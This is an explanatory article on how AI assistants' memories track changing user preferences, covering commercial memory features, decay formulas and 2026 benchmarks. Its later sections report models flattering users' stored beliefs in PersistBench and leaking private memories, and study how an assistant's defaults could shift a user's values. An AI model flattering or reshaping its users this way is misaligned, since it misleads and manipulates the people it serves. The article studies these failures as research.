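A forgetting factor needs a number to multiply. Most assistants store sentences, and a system can't multiply "puts paid work before free evenings" by 0.95. It can only leave the sentence out, change it, or get the model to give it less weight. This can happen at four points:

1. The system decides what to write down. If it ignores Dana's remark about a late call, the remark is lost unless the assistant can also search old conversations.
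2. It combines new notes with old ones. When Dana says she wants her evenings back, it might replace "takes late calls", reword it, or keep both notes.
3. It picks notes for the current conversation. A note that it doesn't pick has no influence that day, though it stays on file.
4. The model weighs the notes in its input against each other and against what the user has just said.

Developers have the least control over how the model weighs the notes. If the input contains both "takes late calls" and "wants evenings free", the system's design doesn't determine how much each one counts. Adding dates may not be enough, since Son and colleagues' 2023 model did no better when each judgment came with its time step. Stating the change in the note's wording is safer, as in "took late calls until September 2026".

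### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do

ChatGPT's first memory system, launched in April 2024, forgot almost nothing on its own. It saved a note when the user gave a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember a trip, and OpenAI says it keeps such notes until the user deletes them. OpenAI acknowledges in *Dreaming*, published in June 2026, that the notes tend to go stale. The company also said, in a statement quoted by the technology site Thurrott, that they could contradict one another.

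In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which reads past chats and revises what ChatGPT remembers. The version released in June 2026 also updates memories as time passes, so after a trip "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". OpenAI reports a substantial improvement on questions whose right answer changes over time.

OpenAI's examples of staying current are a trip and a birthday party. These are much easier to handle than Dana's preference for work, which has no end date. The process can calculate when a note about a trip expires from the date the trip ends. To revise the note about Dana's preference, it has to detect that her recent conversations no longer fit the note and determine whether they reflect a change or a bad month.

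Users of the newer system can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers and correct it by typing into it. A "Sources" list under some answers shows which chats, notes or files contributed, and users can mark a source as not relevant. But OpenAI warns that the summary can omit details and the list can omit factors, so Dana may be unable to find out why ChatGPT still treats her as someone who works late. People who keep the older list of saved notes may also get version history and automatic prioritization, depending on their plan. OpenAI's help page doesn't explain how the prioritization works or whether a note's age affects it.

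A memory that Dana deletes from ChatGPT can come back. Turning memory off doesn't delete her past chats, and ChatGPT may create new memories from them if she turns memory back on. To remove something permanently, she has to delete it everywhere it appears, including the summary, saved notes, archived chats, files and connected apps.

Claude writes its notes during the conversation. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains that Claude stores them as short files, one per topic, which the user can read, edit or delete. The older system, which some business customers still have, summarizes past chats every 24 hours. With the new one, if a user mentions that she has stopped taking late calls, her next conversation can reflect it. A passing complaint could get into the files just as quickly. Anthropic's pages don't specify whether Claude waits for confirmation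 before it changes a file, and they don't mention notes fading with age.

The new design also keeps topics after the conversations they came from are deleted, whereas under the older system, Anthropic says, deleting a conversation removes it from the summary. Claude doesn't go back to conversations held while memory was paused. If Dana paused memory for a twenty-week sabbatical, Claude would return to its old notes about her with no sign that they might be out of date.

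By default, Claude doesn't store sensitive topics such as health, religious beliefs and politics. This protects privacy, but it excludes some of the things about a person that change least. Religious identity, for example, hardly changed in the surveys that Edelmann and colleagues analyzed. A user can choose to include these topics, and if she later reverses that choice, Claude removes what it saved about them.

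Gemini combines statements the user enters with what it learns from past chats. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* describes how to add statements in the settings or during a chat. The memory of past chats is on by default, according to Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*, but users can switch it off. They can also view and manage a memory summary, and Gemini can show when it used personal context. In 2026 this memory also became available in the app's voice mode, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini Live can now access your past chats Memory, Connected Apps info* (2026).

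By default, Google also deletes a user's Gemini activity once it is 18 months old, though she can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit. This is a privacy setting, not an estimate of how fast people change, but it works like a sliding window. Suppose evidence about a value arrives steadily and should lose half its weight each year. Evidence older than 18 months would then carry 35 percent of the total weight, and an assistant that has only the chat record would lose all of it. The 3-month setting would discard 84 percent and the 36-month setting about 13 percent.

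### Decay curves borrowed from human memory

Researchers have given older notes less weight since at least 2023, when Joon Sung Park and colleagues built Generative Agents, a simulated town in which a language model controlled 25 characters. When a character needed a memory, the system ranked the character's memories by relevance, importance and recency. It multiplied the recency score by 0.995 for every hour of game time since the character had last retrieved the memory, which gives a half-life of almost six days.

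MemoryBank, a chatbot memory system by Wanjun Zhong and colleagues, used a forgetting curve inspired by the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who in 1885 published measurements of how fast he forgot lists of meaningless syllables. The strength of a memory falls as $e^{-t/k}$, where $t$ is the time since the last recall and $k$ starts at 1 and rises by 1 with each recall.

Ebbinghaus's curve describes how people forget information that is still correct, whereas an assistant can keep a note unchanged for years after it has stopped being true. Strengthening a memory with each recall is also risky. If an assistant looked up the note "Dana takes late calls" every time a client rang, the note would become more durable each week without any new evidence from Dana that it was still true.

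### Two averages and the gap between them

Sun, Zhang and Zeng (2025), in *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents*, use both a sliding window and a fading average in a chatbot. After each turn of a conversation, their system scores five features of style: tone, emotion, length, formality and how much information each word carries. For each numerical feature, it blends the window's average at turn $t$, $S_t$, with the fading average, $E_t$:

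$$\hat w_t=a\,S_t+(1-a)\,E_t$$

Here $a$ is the window's share of the blend. The system converts the result into an instruction, such as a request for a brief, humorous reply, and adds it to the model's input, so the model needs no retraining.

If the window is short and the forgetting factor high, the two averages separate when the user's style changes. Sun and colleagues turn the gap into a signal:

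$$C_t=\frac{|S_t-E_t|}{\epsilon+\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(S)+\operatorname{Var}(E)}}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. When $C_t$ passes a threshold, the system can rewrite its instruction or reorganize its memory.

Suppose the formality of Dana's messages suddenly rises from 0.2 to 0.8, and the system uses a window of five messages, a forgetting factor of 0.9 and $a=0.5$. After five formal messages, the window average is 0.80 and the fading average is 0.45, so the blend is 0.62. The gap between the two averages is then at its peak of 0.35. After twenty formal messages, the gap is only 0.07 because the fading average is close to 0.8.

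A temporary change sets off the same signal as a lasting one, and can set it off twice. If Dana goes back to casual messages after five formal ones, the gap still peaks at 0.35, then reaches 0.15 in the other direction five messages later. The denominator also treats the two averages as independent, although both include the latest five messages. If the variances are those of the averages themselves, the denominator here is about 70 percent larger than the typical gap caused by noise, so a threshold of 2 works like one of 3.4.

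A more serious problem is that the system measures length and information density from the assistant's own replies. If the assistant rambles for a week and Dana doesn't object, the system records that she likes long answers. When the assistant accepts a late call, the equivalent mistake about values would be to count that as Dana's choice.

Sun and colleagues added their mechanism to existing memory systems and report better answers on LoCoMo, a set of 50 long conversations with about 300 turns each. Its questions ask about facts from the conversations, and the scores measure how much an answer overlaps with a reference answer. LoCoMo wasn't built around changing preferences, so a system could score well on it while misjudging how a user's style had changed.

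### A lifespan for each memory

Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Some Memories Must Fade*, let their system choose how long each memory should last. It stores memories in the model's weights instead of as text. They attach a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, to a language model with 1.7 billion parameters and train it briefly on each new fact. The adapter has 32 columns of weights, and each kind of fact gets a pair of them. When $\Delta t$ days pass between events, column $i$ shrinks:

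$$B_i \leftarrow B_i\,e^{-\Delta t/\tau_i}$$

A small controller network decides whether to store a fact, how strongly to train on it, and which of five decay time constants $\tau$ to use. These range from 25 to 20,000 days, giving half-lives from 17 days to 38 years. Another adapter reads the memory and answers "Unknown" when little of it is left.

Real chat histories seldom show when a fact stopped being true, so Vijayvargiya and Lokesh had a language model write 909 simulated histories, each covering about two to four years, and label how long every fact stays valid. A user's job might stay the same for years, but what they had for breakfast is out of date the next day. The test used 15 histories that the controller hadn't seen. The correct answer is the fact while it is valid and "Unknown" afterwards. The table shows results for two of the five classes of fact, along with balanced accuracy,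 which weights all five equally.

| System | Balanced accuracy | Stable facts | Transient facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training method designed to prevent forgetting | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Text notes, managed by a model of the same size | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Text notes, with a trained manager | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| Separate lifespans | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Separate lifespans, every fact in the right columns | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
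| One lifespan for all, every fact in the right columns | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Oracle | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.77 |

The oracle uses the same kind of memory but receives the true labels for how long each fact lasts. The controller scored 0.56, which is 86 percent of the oracle's score. A retrieval system, which stores text notes and looks them up when needed, scored 0.50. Training the retrieval system's manager raised its score to 0.55, which ties with the controller given the margins of error. When given the true labels, retrieval scored 0.64 with the small model and 0.82 with a much larger one. Where the system keeps its memories therefore seems to matter less than how well it identifies the expired ones.

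When Vijayvargiya and Lokesh gave every memory the same lifespan, accuracy fell from 0.60 to 0.48. The system kept repeating expired facts, and answered "Unknown" to only 9 percent of questions about transient facts that had expired.

However, the single rate was better for stable facts, at 0.57 compared with 0.39, because memories share columns and each new memory resets the lifespan of the columns it uses. A fact that should last for decades can therefore end up with the short lifespan of a detail like what someone ate for lunch. In a sample of questions about stable facts that were still valid, the system had last stored the fact an average of 19 days before the questions it succeeded on and 537 days before those it failed on. Most values would be in the stable class, so the design is weakest on the memories an assistant like Dana's needs most. Reserving extra columns for long-lived facts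 raised their recall from 33 to 70 percent when every fact went to the right columns, but doubled the storage.

The controller needs the user's history because the same statement can hold for years for one user and weeks for another. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh estimate that even the best possible prediction from wording alone would therefore explain about 36 percent of the variance in stability ($R^2=0.36$). Their own predictor explained 22 percent on wordings it hadn't seen.

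The 36 percent figure comes from simulated users whom the researchers designed to differ. The researchers also replaced specific words with placeholders, so the predictor's input showed that someone had a favorite fruit but not which one. Real messages may reveal more, as when someone says she has been a vegetarian since childhood.

Removing the controller's summary of the user's history lowered accuracy only from 0.60 to 0.58, while removing the wording lowered it to 0.47. The stored memories still reflected earlier remarks, so this test didn't remove the past completely. History mattered most for facts that came up once and stayed valid for a few weeks or months. Without it, recall of those facts fell from 82 to 58 percent. A single mention doesn't show whether something is a habit or an exception, but the user's other remarks can help.

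If memories are stored in an adapter's weights, Dana can't read them and correct a sentence, as she can with a list of topics. The accuracy figures don't measure this drawback.

### Recording the change itself

*TRANSMEM* (2026) keeps the old preference and links it to the new one. In its opening example, someone who liked quick workouts alone joins a hiking group and comes to prefer longer outings with other people. An ordinary system might retrieve both preferences and leave the model to work out how they are related. TransMem stores the change as a record with five parts:

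$$z=(s^-,\,s^+,\,r,\,g,\,t_{\text{valid}})$$

A record of a change can include the old state, the new state, the type of change, the reason for it, and the date the new state began. A record for Dana might read "took late calls; now keeps evenings free; replaced; paid off her loan; September 2026". The reason helps predict later changes, because Dana might start taking late calls again if she took out a new loan.

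To find such changes, the system sorts messages by topic. If a message is about a familiar topic but mostly mentions new people, activities or things, the system puts it in a buffer as a possible change. Once the buffer is full, a language model compares its contents with older facts and writes a record for each change it detects. The system stores every message, so the evidence remains even if a change is missed.

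The buffer prevents one odd remark from changing Dana's profile, but it counts messages without weighting them by the strength of their evidence. Messages from three weeks with a houseguest could fill it, while a plain announcement that she has given up late calls would not change the profile until more messages arrived. The format also records sudden changes better than gradual ones, which have no single date.

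When the user asks a question, TransMem retrieves relevant facts and follows links from them to the change records, stopping when the next record isn't relevant enough. On one benchmark with a small model, following the links raised accuracy to 56.8 percent, from 54.3 percent when the system looked up change records as separate pieces of text. With longer histories, however, the change records didn't affect the quality of recommendations and lowered scores for suggesting new ideas by about 3 points.

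### Fading, overwriting and deleting

Overwriting a note when the user contradicts it takes effect immediately and leaves other notes unchanged, however old they are. But it is an update with a gain of 1, as described earlier, so one tired remark on a Thursday could replace the evidence of fifty choices that show Dana puts work first. Overwriting also depends on the system recognizing a contradiction, and users often don't state one clearly. The cyclist, for example, mentioned only a broken leg.

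Fading by age can deal with a marathon plan that the user stopped mentioning, because it doesn't need the user to contradict the old note. Its weakness is treating silence as evidence of change. Someone who told her assistant about a nut allergy two years ago has no reason to bring it up again, but the note is as important as ever.

The better method depends on how the note is likely to become false. A note about a trip should expire on the trip's end date. A note about an allergy or an employer should stay until the user says otherwise. The assistant should become less confident in a note about a value as it ages, but shouldn't drop it after one contrary remark. A text note can support this if it includes its evidence, for example "chose work in 45 of 50 clashes, most recently in March". If the note only says "puts work first", the assistant can't tell whether it should ask the user if that's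 still true.

It is usually better to keep a user's old values on record, with dates, than to delete them, since people sometimes return to what they valued before. But an old record that isn't marked as old is dangerous, as it was in the TEPA tests for the agent that only added entries to its memory. The assistant should therefore retrieve an old value only together with the note that replaced it, as TransMem's records allow.

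The exception is a user who wants the information deleted, which change records make harder. If Dana deletes the note "takes late calls", the record of her change still contains the old preference, along with the loan that explained it. *TRANSMEM* recommends letting users inspect, correct and delete what the system stores. For deletion to work, the system would also have to remove or rewrite every change record that mentions the deleted preference.

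## Tests of whether assistants notice changed preferences

An assistant can have an accurate record of how its user has changed and still act on what she used to want. Several research groups published tests of this in 2026. Most count how often an assistant relies on something that is no longer true of its user. A few count how often it brings up a true memory where it doesn't belong. The users are at least partly simulated, because scoring the tests requires knowing when a preference changed, and nobody can say that for certain about a real person.

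### An old preference among five answers

For *HORIZONBENCH* (April 2026), Li, Paranjape and colleagues chose the preference changes first and then generated the conversations. Their software keeps a graph of each simulated user's preferences, some of which depend on others, as restaurant choices depend on diet. Occasionally a life event changes several preferences at once. The user mentions the event to her assistant but doesn't say what she now prefers. The test has 360 users, each with six months of conversations that average about 4,300 turns.

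One of them, Mei Ling Chen, runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. After a breakup in September, she likes the assistant to comfort her with stories. By the end of November she has had a fire at the restaurant, won a heritage award and announced a run for city council, and her preference in the graph has changed to step-by-step plans. In December she is nervous about a radio debate and wants a confidence boost. The model being tested reads her history and picks one of five replies. One fits her current preference, one is a story of the kind she used to like, and the other three fit other styles.

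Claude Opus 4.5, the best of 25 models, picked the right reply 52.8 percent of the time. Ten models scored below the 20 percent expected from guessing. Li and colleagues also had three human annotators answer each of about 900 questions. The majority's choice matched the official answer 64 percent of the time in one round and 56 percent in another. The researchers improved the questions after these rounds, so people might do better on the final version.

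When a preference had changed, the models' wrong answers matched the old preference more often than chance would predict. Each question had four wrong replies, so a model that erred at random would pick the old preference in 25 percent of its wrong answers. On a 981-question part of the test, the average was 38 percent, and all 25 models were above 25 percent. The table compares this result with four variants of the test.

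| Version | Right on unchanged preferences | Right on changed preferences | Errors that picked the old preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28.9% | 26.0% | 38% |
| Shorter histories | 31.4% | 25.7% | 48% |
| Preferences stated plainly | 29.0% | 27.2% | 50% |
| Preferences only hinted at | 28.6% | 25.0% | 59% |
| Easier questions | 40.3% | 37.9% | 54% |

Shorter histories didn't help with changed preferences, even though the user had expressed the relevant preference no more than two weeks earlier. However, only 233 of the questions in that version involved a change, and the histories were still about 95,000 tokens long, or roughly 70,000 words. The last column is also hard to interpret, because the standard wording falls between the two rewrites in plainness but has a lower share of old-preference errors than either. Something about the rewriting other than clarity must have raised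 the share.

### Do the models forget too slowly?

Li and colleagues call this pattern belief-update failure, meaning the model finds the old preference but doesn't revise it. The results only weakly support the idea that assistants should forget faster.

Across the whole test, the models averaged 27.9 percent on unchanged preferences and 25.1 percent on changed ones. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 54.8 and 51.3 percent. A model that remembered everything but never revised it would get nearly all the unchanged preferences right and nearly all the changed ones wrong. Most of the test's difficulty must therefore affect users whose preferences haven't changed almost as much as those whose preferences have.

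Assistants moderately favor the old preference. If 74 percent of their answers about changed preferences are wrong and 38 percent of those wrong answers pick the old preference, they pick it in about 28 percent of all answers. If their errors were random, they would pick it in 18.5 percent. Even if all of that excess turned into right answers, average accuracy would rise only from 26 to about 36 percent.

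Much of the difficulty comes from how Li and colleagues selected the questions. They gave each candidate question to five models without the full history and kept it only if all five got it wrong, which left about 9 percent of 45,006 candidates. This sensibly excludes questions that don't require memory, but it also removes questions whose right answer looks best at first glance, so a model that picks whichever answer looks best will do worse than chance. Li and colleagues attribute the scores below 20 percent to models being drawn to the old preference, but eight of the ten models with such scores also scored below 20 percent on unchanged preferences, where there is no old preference to choose. When the researchers also admitted questions that only three or four of the five models got wrong, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 53 to 74 percent.

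Some of the official answers are also doubtful. The reply meant to give Mei Ling a step-by-step plan compares her to the Liberty Bell and offers her a slogan, but contains no steps. Annotators found similar faults in early versions, and the published example suggests that some remain. Nobody could be sure from a council campaign, either, that she now wants steps rather than quick bullet points, another of the options.

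Faster forgetting would reduce the old preference's influence, but it wouldn't reveal the new one. Often the assistant would do better to ask the user, and a multiple-choice test gives no credit for asking.

The scores are also dated. The newest models in the test came out in February 2026, and much stronger ones have appeared since. General ability isn't a safe basis for guessing how those would score, because it predicted scores poorly even among the 25 models tested. For example, GPT-5 scored 13.5 percent, well behind the older GPT-4o at 24.6 percent.

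### Noticing a change and acting on it

STALE, the test with the injured cyclist, shows more clearly where models fail because it uses three kinds of question for every scenario. The first is whether the old fact still holds. The second assumes that it does, and the model has to object. The third is an ordinary request that mentions neither the old fact nor the new one. In half of the scenarios, the later remark is about the same thing as the earlier one, as when someone who lived in Seattle sets up utilities in Portland. In the other half, the change is indirect, like the broken leg that rules out cycling.

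The table shows the results Chao and colleagues published in May 2026 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best existing model, and for CUPMem, their own memory system.

| Kind of question | Gemini 3.1 Pro, same matter | Gemini 3.1 Pro, indirect | CUPMem, same matter | CUPMem, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the user still cycle to work? | 92% | 69% | 91% | 89% |
| The user cycles daily, so plan the bike's maintenance | 30% | 14% | 78% | 75% |
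| Suggest a commute for this week | 71% | 55% | 32% | 43% |

Gemini usually recognized the change when asked directly, but it followed a request that assumed the old state. An assistant like Dana's, which answers messages from clients, might say when asked that she has given up late calls and still book one for a client who writes, "Since Dana takes calls in the evening, how about eight?"

Finding the new information was not enough for memory systems to solve the problem. LightMem, the best of the five existing systems tested, retrieved it for 77.5 percent of the first two kinds of question. The problem began earlier, when the new evidence came in. The old note was among the three entries LightMem looked up in about 60 percent of cases, but the system marked only 3.3 percent of those notes for updating. Both versions stayed in memory, and the model often relied on the old one.

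When CUPMem stores new evidence, it decides whether to keep each old note that the evidence might affect, mark it stale, replace it or record that the current state is unknown. This raised the overall score of GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, from 8.7 to 68.0 percent. However, CUPMem did worse than Gemini on ordinary requests, so it was much better at blocking an outdated assumption than at using the new information. Its weaker underlying model may be part of the reason.

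AI agents have difficulty acting on a preference even when they know it. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) tested agents on arranging deliveries, local services and travel for 56 simulated users with more than 2,000 preferences. Between tasks, preferences could appear, disappear or change. Evidence of these preferences was scattered through conversations and records of browsing, orders and reviews, mixed with irrelevant or misleading activity. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 50.3 percent of tasks on average, and 33.7 percent on all four attempts.

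That score covers every kind of task, so it doesn't show how many failures came from missing a change. But when Chen and colleagues gave the models each user's true preferences, the average score rose only from 46 to 51 percent for the Claude models and from 44 to 53 percent for the DeepSeek models. Most of the failures would therefore remain even if the models noticed every change.

### What using an outdated fact should cost

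Many tests of memory check whether an answer contains the right facts. An answer that recommends a film by Dana's new favorite director and another by one she has gone off could then get full marks. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, published in April, introduced a test called Memora that deducts points for the second film:

$$\text{score} = \max\bigl(0,\; P - \lambda\,(1-A)\bigr), \qquad \lambda = \frac{N_{\text{old}}}{N_{\text{valid}}+N_{\text{old}}}$$

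Here $P$ is the share of the required valid facts that the answer uses, and $A$ is the share of the outdated facts that it leaves out. The graders check $N_{\text{valid}}$ valid facts and $N_{\text{old}}$ outdated facts.

Suppose there are three valid facts and two outdated ones, so that $\lambda$ is 0.4. An answer that uses all three valid facts and one outdated one scores $1-0.4\times0.5=0.8$. An answer that uses no outdated facts but omits a valid one scores 0.67. As long as the score stays above zero, omitting a valid fact always lowers it more than using an outdated one, because an omission subtracts $1/N_{\text{valid}}$ and an outdated fact subtracts $1/(N_{\text{valid}}+N_{\text{old}})$. In this example, a system would score highest on average if it kept using a doubtful preference until that preference was about 62 percent likely to be out of date. That is a reasonable default, but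 it is lower than the 80 percent that suited Dana's client calls.

Uddin and colleagues tested four language models and six memory systems on ten simulated users, with histories covering a week, a month or a quarter. The best recommendation score was 69 out of 100 for a week of history and 53 for a quarter. Between the week and quarter histories, the average memory system's deduction for outdated facts rose from 18 to 29 points, out of a possible 300 across the three kinds of task. The deduction fell for language models reading the conversations directly, because the longer histories no longer fit in their input and they lost valid facts along with outdated ones.

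The kind of task also matters. The researchers examined 25 errors from the best memory system for each kind of task. Outdated memories caused 16 of the 25 bad recommendations. When the task was to recall facts or combine them, for example to work out what was left of a budget, most errors came from finding only some of the relevant facts. Forgetting faster would help with outdated memories but could make it harder to find all the relevant facts.

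### Interests that fade or flare up

In these tests, a programmer or a language model scripts the changes in users' preferences. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, August 2026) started from more than a million records of what people on social media liked, saved or skipped over 30 days. To protect privacy, the underlying dataset draws each artificial user from a pool of about ten people with similar interests. A language model then generated a fictional life for each of the 200 users, including chatbot conversations, messages and a calendar.

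Jiang and colleagues sorted 1,554 sustained interests by how they developed:

| Pattern | Share | What an assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforced: the user keeps coming back | 77% | Treat the interest as lasting |
| Diminishing: the user loses interest | 13% | Give old evidence less weight |
| Emerging: a new interest grows | 8% | Notice it early |
| Bursty: a brief spike | 1% | Treat it as temporary unless it returns |

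These shares are a rough guide to how often interests change within a month, but not to how often values do. Each user is a composite, so a fading interest may not belong to any one person. The 1 percent figure for brief spikes is probably far too low for everyday life, because Jiang and colleagues counted only sustained interests. A month is also too short to tell a lasting change from a six-week enthusiasm.

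The test includes questions asked after a short-term interest, such as shipping a car or planning a cruise, has expired. GPT-5.5 with a written summary of the user scored highest, at about 80 percent, but relied on the expired interest in 26 percent of cases. With Mem0, a commercial system that looks up short, dated facts, the same model scored 57 percent and relied on the expired interest in 51 percent of cases. A fact about cruises matches a question about holidays equally well before and after the cruise. Claude Opus 4.8, which searched the raw records with software tools, scored 66 percent.

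In a related task, the systems ranked posts for the user's feed before and after a short-term interest ended. The scores, which are higher when the right posts appear nearer the top, ranged from 45 to 60 out of 100. This task resembles the problem of Dana's flu more than the other tests do, because a system has to use a passing interest while it lasts and then stop using it. But a system that always followed the latest activity might also do well on this task, and it would judge Dana's values poorly.

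### True memories in the wrong place

An assistant can also misuse a memory that is up to date. If Dana asks how to write off a laptop for tax, the assistant shouldn't bring up that she now puts her evenings first. Giving old evidence less weight can't prevent this mistake, because the memory is recent and true.

In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models for two failures in how they use memories of a user. Cross-domain leakage occurs when a memory from one part of the user's life affects an answer about another. Sycophancy occurs when the model agrees with the user's stored beliefs, or flatters her self-image, instead of answering objectively. Each question came with 4 to 16 memories. The median model failed on 53 percent of the leakage questions and 98 percent of the sycophancy questions.

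These rates are a poor guide to how often such failures happen in ordinary use. The researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and they counted a question as failed if any one of three replies was bad. Under that rule, a 53 percent failure rate could mean that anywhere from 22 to 53 percent of single replies were bad, depending on how much the questions differ in difficulty. For sycophancy the range is about 72 to 98 percent, which is high even for questions chosen to cause failures. The automatic judge doesn't seem to be a problem, since its ranking of eight models closely matched that of six human annotators.

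The memories caused much of the leakage. When Pulipaka and colleagues randomly swapped the memories between questions, failures fell by a factor of 2 to 12. Models are more likely to use a memory that shares a theme or phrase with the question than a random one. Memories of education and formative experiences were especially likely to appear in answers about health.

The test also has 100 questions that require a memory, so a model can't do well by ignoring everything it knows about the user. GPT-5.2 had the lowest leakage rate, 4 percent, but failed to make full use of relevant memories on 23 percent of these questions. Claude Opus 4.5 failed on only 2 percent of them but had a leakage rate of 18 percent. Both models date from late 2025.

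Stricter retrieval shows the same conflict. When the system included only memories that closely resembled the question, average leakage fell from 50 percent to zero and sycophancy from 88 to 14 percent, but failures on the questions that needed a memory rose from 20 to 97 percent. When another language model chose the memories, leakage fell to 31 percent and failures to use a relevant memory rose from 19 to 27 percent, but sycophancy hardly changed. Selecting relevant memories can still leave sycophancy in place because a stored belief can be relevant to the question and still be a bad reason to agree with the user.

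Jiang and colleagues found that the form of the memory also matters, and that its effect varies by model. Some of their users had recently been through something private, such as a bereavement or losing a job, and then asked about something else. Gemini 3.5 Flash revealed private information in 37 percent of these cases when it read the raw history, but in 6.5 percent when it read its own notes. GPT-5.5 did about equally well either way. Across a wider set of situations that called for restraint, GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with notes, perhaps because it treated everything in the notes as safe to mention.

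### Would these tests catch an assistant that changes too readily?

The tests differ in how much an assistant would lose by revising its view of a user after every bad day.

| Test | Published | Best result | What a hasty assistant would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| HorizonBench, by Li and colleagues | April 2026 | 52.8% | Some of the 41% of questions about unchanged preferences |
| Memora, by Uddin and colleagues | April 2026 | 53 out of 100 for recommendations after a quarter | Points for valid facts it had dropped |
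| STALE, by Chao and colleagues | May 2026 | 55.2% for an existing model, 68.0% for CUPMem | Nothing for doubting a valid memory, since every scenario contains a real change |
| VitaBench 2.0, by Chen and colleagues | May 2026 | 50.3% | Tasks in which it mistook irrelevant activity for a preference |
| PersonaMem-v3, by Jiang and colleagues | August 2026 | About 80% on expired interests | Little, if it dropped each interest as quickly as it adopted it |

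An assistant that updates too hastily would lose points on at least one of the five tests. But none of them includes among its main results how often an assistant gives up a lasting value because of a passing mood. The unchanged preferences in HorizonBench come closest to a control, but none of the wrong answers there is designed to match what a model might wrongly infer from a user's bad week.

STALE even encourages assistants to decide too quickly that a memory is out of date. In one example, a user who has got used to life in Portland later mentions finding a bark scorpion in a boot during dry heat. The model is supposed to conclude that the user no longer lives in Portland. That may be the best guess, but a Portland resident visiting relatives in Arizona could send the same message. An assistant that treated every old memory as doubtful would do well on many of the scenarios, and the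 test has no cases in which doing so would be wrong.

Tuning a system to these scores may also make it report changes too often. In HorizonBench, 59 percent of the questions concern a changed preference. Suppose a system detects 90 percent of real changes and wrongly reports a change in 10 percent of other cases. The table shows how often its reports of change would be right in different populations.

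| Share of preferences that have changed | Where the share comes from | Reports of change that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 59% | Questions in HorizonBench | 93% |
| 21% | Emerging and diminishing interests in PersonaMem-v3 | 71% |
| 2% | Roughly the lasting change over two years on the survey question about abortion | 16% |

The same system that does so well on the test would be wrong five times out of six about convictions that people rarely give up. Preferences about reply style surely change more often than opinions on abortion, so the real figure for most of what an assistant remembers is somewhere in between. For values such as Dana's commitment to her work, it is probably nearer the bottom of the table.

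The missing test wouldn't be hard to build. The software behind HorizonBench already records when and why each preference changes. A developer could add events, such as an illness or a visitor, that change a preference for two weeks before the old one returns, and include the temporary preference among the five answers once the episode is over. Each of these users could have a twin who behaves identically for those two weeks but has changed for good. While the two histories are identical, no assistant could know which user it had, so the scoring should give credit for asking or for making a provisional choice. After that, it should deduct points for missing the lasting change and for holding on to the temporary one.

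## When the assistant helps to cause the change

In tests such as HorizonBench, the user's preferences change on a schedule, whatever the assistant does. The tracking methods don't account for the assistant's behavior either. Each week, a Kalman filter uses the same amount of drift and changepoint detection uses the same chance of a break. But a real assistant decides which invitations Dana sees, how to word a question and what to encourage, and any of these could affect what she comes to value. If they do, the chance that she moves from state $u$ to state $v$ depends on the assistant's action $a$, so $T(u \to v)$ should be $T(u \to v \mid a)$.

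An assistant that ignores its own influence on a user can misread signs of change. Suppose it praises Dana's discipline whenever she takes a late call, and over some months she takes more of them. The assistant records a shift toward work, which is real, but nothing in the record shows that the assistant helped to cause it.

The assistant can also be too quick to conclude that a user's values haven't changed. Suppose it accepts late calls by default and Dana can object. If she still puts work first, she lets 98 percent of the calls stand. If she now prefers her evenings, she still lets 80 percent stand, because correcting the assistant is tiresome. Each call she lets stand therefore multiplies the odds that she puts work first by 0.98/0.80, or about 1.2. If the choice were left to her, suppose she would take 90 percent of the calls if she puts work first and 20 percent if she prefers her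 evenings. Each call she chose to take would then multiply the odds by 4.5, so it takes more than seven uncorrected calls to equal one free choice. An assistant that counts them equally will become too sure that Dana still puts work first, because its own default produced much of the evidence.

An assistant can even become accurate by changing its user. Say it puts Dana's leaning toward work at 8 when her true score is 3. Each week its estimate closes a fraction $g$ of the gap. Because she lives with its decisions, her true score also closes a fraction $c$ of the gap from the other side. The two numbers meet at

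$$\frac{3g+8c}{g+c}$$

With $c=0.02$, an invented figure, the assistant's estimate and Dana's actual value meet at 3.8 if the gain is 0.1 and at 6.3 if it is 0.01. The estimate ends up correct in both cases, but with the lower gain this is mainly because Dana's value has moved toward it. A test of how well the assistant predicts her choices wouldn't reveal the difference.

### A model in which the assistant can move values

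Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a model for such cases. They started from the Markov decision process, the standard description of a system that acts step by step to collect reward. In the standard version, one fixed reward function scores every action. Carroll and colleagues let the score depend on the person's *cognitive state* $\theta$, which covers her preferences, beliefs and moods, and they let the system's actions change that state:

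$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t), \qquad R_{\theta}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

Here $s_t$ is the outside situation at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the system's action. $\mathcal{T}$ gives the probability of each situation and cognitive state that could follow. $R_\theta$ is the rating a person in state $\theta$ would give that step, whether or not she is in state $\theta$ at the time. Dana's present self can therefore rate what the assistant did for her last year. The developer has to choose whose ratings to add up before anyone can say which behavior is best.

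Their main example is a man called Bob. At each step, a system can show him conspiracy theories, which makes him a believer, or leave him alone, which returns him to his natural state. He rates the two actions like this:

| Bob's state | Shown conspiracy theories | Left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | −100 | 10 |
| Believer | 100 | −100 |

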